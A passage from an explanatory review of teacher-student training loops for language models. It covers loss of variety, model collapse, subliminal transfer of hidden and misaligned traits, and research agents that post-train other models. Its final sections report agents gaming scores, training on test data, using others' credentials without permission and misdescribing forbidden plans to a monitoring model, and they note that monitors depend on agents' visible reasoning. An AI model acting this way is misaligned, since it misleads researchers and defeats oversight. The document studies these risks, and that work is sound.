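EVOL-RL also adds a reward for entropy and lets the probability of rare, highly rewarded answers rise faster. In this experiment, removing either one hurt performance more than removing the novelty reward. The novelty reward mattered more when the model trained on MATH-500, a larger set of problems. Removing it there cut the share of 2024 AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 43.2% to 27.0%.

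Variety helps a solver recover from a wrong consensus, because training can't reinforce a correct answer that never appears. Zhou and colleagues measured how often at least one other answer was right when the majority answer was wrong. Between updates 40 and 105, that share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. EVOL-RL also helped when the solver trained with a correct answer key. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised the share of 2024 AIME problems solved in one attempt by 8.5 points, and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts by 12.7 points.

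### A small supply of human questions

Yu and colleagues bring in variety from outside the loop by showing their challenger human-written examples. The number of examples varies at random. When there are none, the challenger produces its own topic, and otherwise the examples push it towards one it might not have produced. The variety and length of its questions stayed stable, unlike those of R-Zero's questions.

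With a 5% sample of the human-written collection, Qwen3-8B-Base improved over R-Zero and scored slightly higher than a model trained on the whole collection. Even a 1% sample, about 2,300 questions, gave nearly half of the improvement over R-Zero. The 5% sample did not fully replace the collection for the four-billion-parameter model, which scored 50.7 with the sample and 54.3 with the whole collection.

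The choice of human questions also affects what the student learns. Questions from one subject usually helped most in that subject, though mathematics questions helped more widely. A developer could steer the loop towards neglected topics by choosing questions about them, but would need to know which topics those were.

### Model collapse and its critics

Researchers had already studied a similar loss of variety in models trained on text written by earlier models. The best-known paper is *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024). *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) summarises that paper's result as an irreversible loss of the tails, meaning the rare kinds of material.

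Loops can narrow by chance alone. If one document in a hundred is about beekeeping, a random sample of 100 documents has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that learns only from that sample can't pass on what the sample left out. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes two other sources of error: a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model. All three errors build up over generations.

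*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) disputes the conclusion that repeated training must end in collapse. In its experiments, collapse did not occur when each generation added its text to the real data instead of replacing it. If every generation adds as much text as the original data contained, the real data still makes up a tenth of the total after nine generations. According to other studies cited in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability also depends on the quality of the first model and on how the amount of training data changes across generations.

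Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means, since the term has at least eight definitions in this literature. The experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* concern test error that grows without limit, which the paper distinguishes from a model settling on a few kinds of output. Preventing that growth in error would not necessarily keep the model's output varied.

Neither result applies directly to teacher-student loops. In the model-collapse experiments, each model imitates a sample of earlier text, and rare material can disappear by chance. In a teacher-student loop, reinforcement learning also removes some kinds of questions because they earn less reward. Larger samples would reduce the effect of chance but not change which questions earn the most reward.

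Outside checks make a loop less like the model-collapse experiments, many of which used unfiltered text. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites evidence that checked machine-made data can be much better for training than unchecked data, and sometimes better than a complete human-written set. Checks can also be biased. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses retraining in a simple statistical model and finds that the benefit depends on the checker's bias, how strictly it filters and how much data the model generates.

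But a check only removes tasks or answers, so it can't add back the kinds that a proposer has stopped writing. Entropy fell in Absolute Zero even with an interpreter as the check, and on GSM8K even with an answer key. Yu and colleagues came closest to keeping real data by using a small supply of human questions, which delayed the plateau seen in R-Zero. Their solver trained for only 100 updates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same supply would keep a much longer loop from narrowing.

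## What the student picks up besides the lesson

A teacher can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. Some are visible in the lessons, like a wrong answer that the student copies. Others leave nothing in the text that a reader would notice, so checking that each task is valid doesn't stop them.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the hidden kind in July 2025, in *Subliminal Learning*. *Nature* published a later version in April 2026. Their main experiment works like this:

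1. A language model receives a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) telling it that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any reply that contains words or has the wrong format. It removed 23% to 38% of the replies, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. The student, a copy of the same model without the owl prompt, trains to imitate these lists.
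5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

After training on number lists from a teacher with an owl prompt, the student says "owl" more often. A control student trains the same way on numbers from a teacher without the prompt, which shows whether number lists in general have this effect. Cloud and colleagues found similar results when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning.

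The researchers also tried a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers. Students trained on its number lists gave harmful answers too, even though a filter had removed numbers with negative associations, according to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the animal experiment and added politicians. Asked for its favourite politician, the control version of Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured him did so in about 78%. But students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The transfer of preferences was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

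The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a filter would have little signal to detect in the lists.

A favourite animal is a very simple trait. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the basic method failed for a more complex belief, "AI is superior to humans", and that even simple preferences passed clearly in only one of four models. More complex traits may need a richer signal. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), Prasanna, Tay and Westover trained students on the teacher's probabilities for its 20 most likely tokens, not just its text. One teacher became far more cheerful as a conversation went on. Its student trained only on single replies, which can't show this change. Yet when they pressed the student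 about its hidden habits, it described this one in over 80% of its answers. This shows that the student had learned about the habit, but not that it behaved the same way.

### Why the same starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect mostly required a teacher and student built on the same base model. They demonstrated a similar effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. When the teacher learns to recognise digits, the extra outputs change too, because both sets of outputs share most of the network's weights. The student then learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs, using images of random noise. It becomes able to recognise digits without training on any, but only if it started from the same random weights as the teacher.

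A theorem in the same paper helps explain this. Let Δ_T be a small change that training made to the teacher's weights. Let Δ_S be the change when the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs. If both started from the same weights, then

Δ_T · Δ_S ≥ 0

whatever inputs the student trains on. The student's step can't take it away from the direction in which the teacher moved.

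A network with two weights shows why. Its output for the input (*a*, *b*) is *a* times the first weight plus *b* times the second. Both models start with weights of (0, 0), and training moves the teacher to (2, 1). For the input (1, 1), the teacher's output is 3 and the student's is 0. To close the gap, the student moves in the direction (3, 3), whose dot product with the teacher's change, (2, 1), is 6 + 3 = 9. For the input (1, −1), the gap is 1 and the student moves in the direction (1, −1). Its second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the dot product is still 2 − 1 = 1. For the input (1, −2), the outputs already match, so the student doesn't move. The dot product is always the square of the gap multiplied by the step size, so it can't be negative.

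The theorem doesn't specify how far the student will move, and the distance could be zero. It also covers only one small step, because the guarantee no longer applies once the student's weights have changed. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) ran the digit experiment 100 times and found that the student's steps stayed aligned with the teacher's trait, but a digit classifier is much simpler than a language model. The owl experiment also doesn't match the theorem's setup, since the owl prompt never changed the teacher's weights and there was no Δ_T for the student to follow.

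### How a prompt ends up in the weights

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for cases where the teacher's trait comes from a prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The owl prompt shifts these numbers, and much of the shift is in one consistent direction. If researchers add that shift to the activations of a model with no owl prompt, the model acts as if it had one. A shift used this way is called a steering vector.

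Blank and colleagues found that a student trained on the teacher's numbers develops a similar shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing, its numbers no longer passed on the preference. When they removed it from a trained student, more than half of the trait disappeared. The shift also helped predict which traits would pass to students. They steered a Qwen model towards each of 16 animals, and students also failed to pick up the four that steering couldn't make it name.

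The same explanation accounts for why the shared base model matters, since different models represent owls by different shifts. A shift taken from OLMo, another model family, made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers generated by a biased Qwen teacher.

Other studies have looked for the signal in the text itself. Earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues traced it to "divergence tokens", the few tokens that would differ between teachers with different preferences. Training on those tokens alone passed on the trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much a biased prompt changed the probability of each token in the teacher's replies. On average, the five most affected tokens accounted for 67% of the total change in a reply for an owl preference and 71% for malicious responses.

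### Whether it is an artefact of cheap training

Most of these experiments train the student with LoRA, which takes less compute than training all the weights. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions of change it can represent. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

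Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the strongest transfer. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, the student with all its weights trained also acquired a strong preference for cats.

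More training on the same lists didn't have this effect. Students with high-rank adapters trained on 10,000 lists forty times still picked up less of the preference than students trained on 25,800 lists twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small set of lists, but with many lists it has to learn what they have in common, and the shared preference is a simple way to capture that. LoRA therefore makes hidden transfer easier but is not required for it. The effect of adding new lists matters for loops because they can generate new lessons indefinitely.

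Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that the trait depends on the system prompt, is easier to reconcile with later work. In one test, a student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. The researchers traced much of the effect to the model's early layers, at the word "Qwen" in the prompt.

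### When the student writes the text

In on-policy distillation, the student trains only on its own writing, which might make it safer than training on the teacher's text. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using a version of Llama with eight billion weights. They trained teachers to give harmful answers to one kind of request, such as for medical advice. The students started from the original model and trained on harmless requests. When students trained on the teacher's text, the researchers first filtered out anything harmful. The table shows how often the students later gave harmful but coherent answers (%).

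| How the student trained | Ordinary requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Matching all the teacher's probabilities on that text | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |

The teachers averaged 83.3%, and the original model averaged 6.7%. Training on ordinary requests therefore passed on most of the harmful behaviour with every method, and on-policy distillation passed on more than copying did. In a further test, the researchers filtered out 15% to 20% of the students' own answers during on-policy distillation, but the students became just as misaligned.

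A teacher can pass on misalignment even when it writes none of the training text. In one experiment, a student learned to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities for each token in correct solutions to mathematics problems, and its rate of harmful answers rose to 21.8%. With a well-behaved teacher, the same methods brought misaligned students back close to their original behaviour. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as on the content of the data.

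Specific errors pass to the student less easily than a general tendency towards bad advice. In one *ErrOPD* (2026) test, the teacher wrote a particular wrong identification code at a fixed place in its output. After 42 updates of on-policy distillation with reverse KL, none of the student's 2,400 answers contained a made-up code in that place. With forward KL, 12.3% did, though never the teacher's exact code. Reverse KL corrects only what the student writes, so an error the student never makes gets no reinforcement. A general tendency can affect the probabilities of many words the student already uses, which may be why it passes much more easily.

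With supervised fine-tuning, the student copies whatever errors the gate lets through, including tricks for passing tests. In SWE-growth, for example, a repair that passed the software tests without fixing the bug would get through, and the student would learn the trick along with the genuine repairs. Removing examples of cheating may not be enough. Askin and colleagues cite a study of models that had learned to game their tests in realistic training. Filtering out the episodes of cheating did not remove the misaligned behaviour that followed.

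### Ten generations of students

If each student becomes the next teacher, a hidden trait might build up or fade. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this with chains of ten students. They trained a Qwen model to name owls when asked to choose an animal. This model wrote number lists to train a fresh copy of the original model, which then wrote lists to train another fresh copy, and so on. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth students in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

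These are averages over three chains. Vo and colleagues picked two of the starting teachers because most of their lists passed the number filter. Some other teachers wrote so many words that the filter rejected nearly everything. So the figures show that a trait can last ten generations, but not how often it would.

When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's standard system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their activations were still shifted in the same general direction as those of the original owl-loving teachers. They then added a tenth-generation student's shift to the original model, again without the system prompt, and the model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. The trait was still in the student's weights, but an ordinary test without the right system prompt would have missed it.

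Every student in these chains started from the original model, which may have helped the trait fade. In most of the loops described earlier, the student keeps its changed weights from round to round, so a hidden trait could accumulate. Vo and colleagues didn't test this.

### What weakens the transfer

In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) add a penalty during training when the student's token probabilities move away from those of the original model. The penalty is strongest in the first pass through the data and then shrinks to zero. They tested it on five models that learned from a biased teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary training raised the probability of the teacher's favourite animal by an average of 3.32 percentage points, and the penalty cut this to 0.85. The students still improved almost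 as much at mathematics, by 22.2 points instead of 23.0. The loss was larger for Llama-3-8B, whose improvement fell from 34.8 to 27.5 points. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well.

Rewording the prompts in the training data was less reliable, and many students still acquired the trait. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried freezing the student's early layers, but this only partly reduced the transfer, and the student got worse at mathematics as they froze more layers.

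Prasanna and colleagues also tested paraphrasing and mixing in text from a trusted model. They consider two other methods effective. One is to train the student with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, so that it is less likely to adopt the trait when the instruction is absent. The other is to use fewer distinct examples and repeat them more often. The second method fits Feng and colleagues' results on the number of lists, but it would be awkward in a loop, where the teacher's role is to supply new examples.

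Feng and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Yanagisawa's penalty. They also kept students close to the original model, by penalising changes to the weights, but this made the hidden transfer stronger. They chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each set-up, and their penalty differs from that of Yanagisawa and colleagues, which applies to changes in what the student would write on the training text, where the signal is. But in one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, which trained students on pairs of better and worse answers, a stronger penalty on changes in the student's outputs also increased the transfer. Developers therefore can't assume that keeping a student close to its starting point will protect it.

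Many defences also depend on knowing which trait to look for, as *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out. A researcher who suspects that a student has picked up a preference for owls can measure how often it mentions them, but a developer running a loop usually has no particular trait in mind.

### Copies of one model, and a record of who taught whom

Teacher-student loops often meet the main condition for hidden transfer, which is that the teacher and student start from the same model. R-Zero and SOAR both begin with two copies of one model, and in self-distillation a model teaches itself. Both copies already share the original model's traits, so the risk comes from traits the teacher acquires later, perhaps because they increase its reward.

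The risk probably varies with the kind of teaching. The evidence is strongest for students that imitate the teacher's text or match its probabilities. R-Zero's solver does neither, since its challenger supplies only questions, and none of these experiments shows that questions alone can carry a hidden trait. In a different setting, however, Feng and colleagues took existing pairs of better and worse answers, selected those that a model with a preference for owls would be especially likely to rank the same way, and trained students on them. The students picked up the preference even though the teacher had written none of the answers. A model that only judges or filters a student's lessons might have a similar influence.

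Using a teacher from another model family should weaken the hidden signal but won't always remove it. Feng and colleagues found some weak transfer between different base models. Prasanna and colleagues saw much less transfer from a 70-billion-weight Llama model to an eight-billion-weight one than to a student with the same base as the teacher, though the smaller student's size may also have contributed.

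Since the lessons may show no sign of the trait, it helps to record where they came from. If someone finds a harmful trait in a teacher, a record of which checkpoint taught which student would show which other models need checking. The record should cover every model that wrote, judged or selected lessons. It should also include the system prompt used in training, because Vo and colleagues' students mentioned owls only when that prompt was present, as well as the number of different examples and the training method, because the same teacher's lists can have almost no effect in one set-up and a large effect in another.

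Developers would also need to keep old checkpoints. Vo and colleagues could measure the silent trait only because they still had the original model and the owl-loving teachers to compare with the students. Such a record can't reveal a trait that nobody has noticed in any of the models, and it will have gaps wherever the training data includes web text that an unknown model may have written.

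## Agents that run another model's training

The teachers described so far all work within a training method that people designed. A research agent also chooses the method. It is a language model with access to a computer and the task of improving another model. The agent reads earlier results, proposes a method, writes the data or code, trains the student, tests it and tries again. This work belongs to the stage that developers call post-training, which follows the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text.

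Usually only the student's weights change. The agent adapts by keeping notes and reading the results of earlier attempts, so the loop is still closed.

SOAR's teacher also earned rewards for the student's progress, but it could affect that progress only by writing questions. A research agent can write and run programs, which gives it more ways to help the student, but also to raise the score without helping.

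### Correcting ten kinds of bad behaviour

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce problems such as sycophancy and political bias. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The study's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made a broader claim.

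The ten failures are sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), complying with disguised harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in a document, power seeking, deception, making claims that a source doesn't support, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The students had between two and seven billion weights.

Three to five public benchmarks measure each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculate the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved, as EDUARDO does, so a student that goes from 0.60 to 0.80 has achieved half. The agent's score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* fractions. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.40, while their ordinary average is 0.57. If the student fails to improve on any benchmark, the score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving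 the student on only the easiest one.

Each failure gets its own team of agents:

1. Four agents survey the research literature.
2. Five research agents then work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the others' results, chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects methods that break the rules. The agent may not use benchmark data, and it may not train the student on text from itself or from any larger model.
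4. The agent trains the student for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program tests the student and returns the score. It disqualifies a method that clearly harms mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.
6. The agent shares the result and starts again in a fresh session with its notes, for up to 48 hours.

Because text from other models is banned, the agents have to find a training method instead of having the student copy a better-behaved model. The ban also blocks the most direct way for another model's hidden traits to pass to the student. Nearly three-quarters of the methods used the student's own writing. For sycophancy, 98% trained the student on its own non-sycophantic answers. According to Anthropic, Claude improved on the published version of this technique by steering the student's activations while it wrote the answers, which made them cleaner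 examples.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained student on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still helped when Chen and colleagues applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The final test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another over several turns, and the trained students did better in almost every comparison. The Petri result is less prone to selection bias than the benchmark result, because the researchers had used the benchmark to choose which methods to test further.

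When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The check on general capabilities was fairly lenient, since it rejected a student only if the confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's. A student could therefore pass with a small loss, or with any loss in an ability that the three tests don't cover.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

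Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, all of whom had published on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea on each of the seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

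The agents could try something, see the score and adjust, while the researchers never saw a test result. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. People might have fixed this with a second attempt.

The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and their scores had random error with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

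Anthropic's summary makes Claude's advantage over human researchers look larger than it was. For deception, it reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The human figure averages six people's proposals, while Claude's averages the final results of several runs, each of which could keep the best of many attempts. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

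In a separate test, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents had already read the literature, so human research may still have helped them.

People still decided most of what counted as success. They chose the failures and the students, selected and validated the benchmarks, wrote the rules and set the computing budget. They also decided which abilities the student must not lose. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that people build the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

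### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the main experiments, a capable model trained much smaller ones. Chen and colleagues also had a slightly weaker model train a stronger one, which is closer to how a developer might use today's model to train its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The two models scored 156 and 158 respectively on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of Anthropic's usual programme.

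Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not choose the training method. It had to address all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any data set that made one of them significantly worse. They also rejected data that made the student refuse more harmless requests or notice more often that it was being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public data sets, and closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

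The training used very few examples. Tülu 3, an openly documented training programme, used about 300,000 pairs of better and worse answers, 125 times as many. But Sonnet 5 was working towards one audit, and the 65% is the best result from its attempts on that same audit. A normal alignment programme also has to deal with behaviour outside these ten categories. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive the further reinforcement learning on other tasks that a developer would usually want to do.

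### Training a strong student with weak labels

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an earlier experiment on a problem that may arise when models become more capable than the people supervising them. In that experiment, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. A model with half a billion weights labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and a student with four billion weights learned from those labels.

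The measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − weak model)/(student trained on true labels − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and a student trained on true labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75, because it closes 15 points of the 20-point gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

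The agents could submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked, so they were partly optimising for that test. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the methods on new tasks, marking mathematics and marking computer code. The best method worked on both tasks, while the other worked only on mathematics.

They also tried one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the score by half a percentage point, which is within the range of chance. The way the method works helps explain this. It combines the weak model's label with the strong model's own initial opinion, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the weak model picks reply A and is right 70% of the time in cases like this, but the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. The combined probability is

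(0.7 × 0.2)/(0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

so the method now favours reply B. If the strong model has no clear opinion and gives A 50%, the answer is simply 0.7 and the weak label stands. At production scale, the strong model's opinions were too faint to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues think a better way of asking for those opinions might have worked. The method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, so this trial doesn't show how the best one would do at that scale.

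The agents' search could narrow, as a proposer's questions do. Agents that chose their own directions soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own labels. Giving each agent a different starting direction kept the ideas more varied and led to faster progress. This seems to conflict with the August study, where different human ideas did not help. The results may differ because the later agents started from a survey of the literature. When Chen and colleagues removed that survey for sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each figure comes from a single run.

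### Agents compared with the developers' own tuning

Research groups outside Anthropic have tested how well agents do at ordinary post-training. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a base model, one GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on a named benchmark. When it came out in March, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions tuned by the models' own developers.

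Newer agents have come closer. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) lists results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B-Base. The table shows percentage scores for four of the seven tests and the weighted average of all seven.

| Who tuned the model | Using software tools | School mathematics | Open-ended chat | Health questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.0 | 21.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
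| Its developer, Alibaba | 84.0 | 82.2 | 49.2 | 29.6 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5 | 75.0 | 13.6 | 27.5 | 36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.0 | 51.5 | 37.2 | 32.6 | 30.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0 | 76.4 | 28.5 | 34.9 | 30.3 |

The best agent achieved about four-fifths of the developer's improvement. It beat the developer at using software tools but did much worse at open-ended chat. The comparison favours the agents, because they train for one test at a time while the developer's version has to handle many kinds of task. The March and November averages don't give an exact rate of progress, because the November figures cover only one base model.

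In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) at Amazon tried a much larger student. They entered their system in a public competition to make a 30-billion-weight Nemotron model better at logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same training code, which people had prepared and checked. One agent repeated the standard recipe to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change. Another agent then used a summary of the results to write instructions for the next round. The agents kept no memory, because an earlier design in which specialised agents passed on unfinished work had let unnoticed changes build up.

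| Round | Internal test | Competition leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training by agents | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

On 1 June 2026, the system ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, just behind the best human score of 0.87. But the people who prepared the starting code had already reached 0.80. The system also used leaderboard scores to decide what to try next, so the leaderboard was not a fully independent test.

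In the third round, the agents found ways to raise the internal score sharply, mostly on equation puzzles, with almost no effect on the leaderboard score. The system then told the next agents to distrust gains on the internal test, and the leaderboard score rose slightly while the internal score fell. People had already written into the system's permanent instructions that it should trust the leaderboard and watch for a gap between the two scores, so it had a good deal of help with what Shi and colleagues present as its discovery. The system did work out for itself where the internal test had stopped being useful. The last two rounds gained only 0.01 each, and the campaign ran only once, so chance may have played a part.

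*EvoTrainer* (2026) supports the idea that an agent should look beyond a single score. Its agent revises both the training recipe and the tools it uses to diagnose the student. It did better in mathematics, coding and software repair than an agent guided by scores alone. The score-guided agent left the coding student worse than before training.

### Editing the weights directly

An agent can also change a student without training it. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved a small language model by editing its weights. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with Claude Opus 5.5.

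The student, Qwen3.5-0.8B, tended to get stuck in loops until it hit the length limit. Astra could inspect the student's weights and run it on 50 batches of practice problems. Astra traced the looping to one direction in the student's activations, similar to a steering vector, and found two layers that kept adding it. It then subtracted that direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The student's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%.

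Astra probably taught the student very little mathematics. The student could apparently already solve many of the problems but rarely finished an answer. Kundu's results support this. Claude raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1% with a different edit, which changed only how the model chooses its next token, for example by making it more likely to stop reasoning. Making the student's token choices more random raised the score to between 20.9% and 22.1% on its own. Neither Astra nor Claude could improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops.

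Ordinary training can fix this fault too. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) changed 1,398 weights in nine minutes of training on one graphics processor, using the student's own answers. It also found that Astra's edit rarely ended the circling when answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but worked better at the original experiment's 32,000-token limit.

Adding a new skill is harder, but at least one agent has done it. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), Claude Code wrote new components that let a small model add large numbers exactly. In all ten sessions, the resulting model made no errors on numbers of up to 30 digits, though the agent could test it only on numbers of up to 12 digits. The components switch on only for the task they were written for, so they don't improve the model in general. Few models can do this kind of work. *IWIBench* (2026) found the ability mostly in Astra and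 one other recent model, and almost no sign of it in models with public weights.

A direct edit to a model's weights bypasses the data gate because there are no training examples to check. But a developer can record exactly which weights changed and reverse the edit.

### What the score rewards

In all these loops, the agent's score is the student's test result, which mixes three things:

score = real improvement + luck + the effect of tampering with the test

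A teacher rewarded for its student's progress shares the student's interests as long as it can't raise the test score in any other way. If it can, points gained in other ways, such as by luck, count the same even though they don't help the student. For example, if a new idea usually adds one point and rerunning the same method could add two by luck, an agent that cares only about the score will rerun the method.

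In *PostTrainBench*, some agents trained on the test questions or submitted a model someone else had already tuned. Some also used other people's access credentials without permission to produce training data. In Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment, agents found accidental patterns in the data that revealed the labels, kept the luckiest of many training runs, and used the scoring system's replies to work out hidden answers. The researchers had not predicted any of this, and the agents found new ways to cheat after the old ones were blocked. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict.

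The August study had better protection against cheating. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions and never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to the held-out data. Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. The other 13 involved more deliberate deception, such as imitating a benchmark in the training data or misdescribing a forbidden plan to the model that reviewed it. None of the 39 became a reported method, and only one, a resubmission that scored higher by chance, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

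The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where they often stated what they were doing. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and an agent that tried harder might leave less evidence.

The incentive to cheat would be stronger if developers also used the score to train the agent. In the experiments above, a successful cheat could mislead the researchers and the other agents, but it did not change the agent's weights. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) takes a step towards training the agent by generating many post-training tasks and recording agents' attempts at them, so that a model can learn post-training from the recordings. The outer loop needs its own data gate, because choosing recordings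 by the student's score alone would also select successful cheats, which the next agent would then learn.

Honest agents can also produce misleading results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check, so an agent's work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers might then be confident that a model was safe when it wasn't. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing failures that already had good benchmarks. A failure that nobody has seen yet has no benchmark, so a research agent of this kind has no score to improve.

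## Testing the student before it is used outside training

Developers usually first test a student inside the loop, long before they consider releasing it. In many loops, the next round starts from the newly trained student, and in some the student also begins writing the lessons, so one bad version can spoil later ones. To guard against this, developers can require a new student to pass a promotion test before it replaces the current one.

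### Beating the current player

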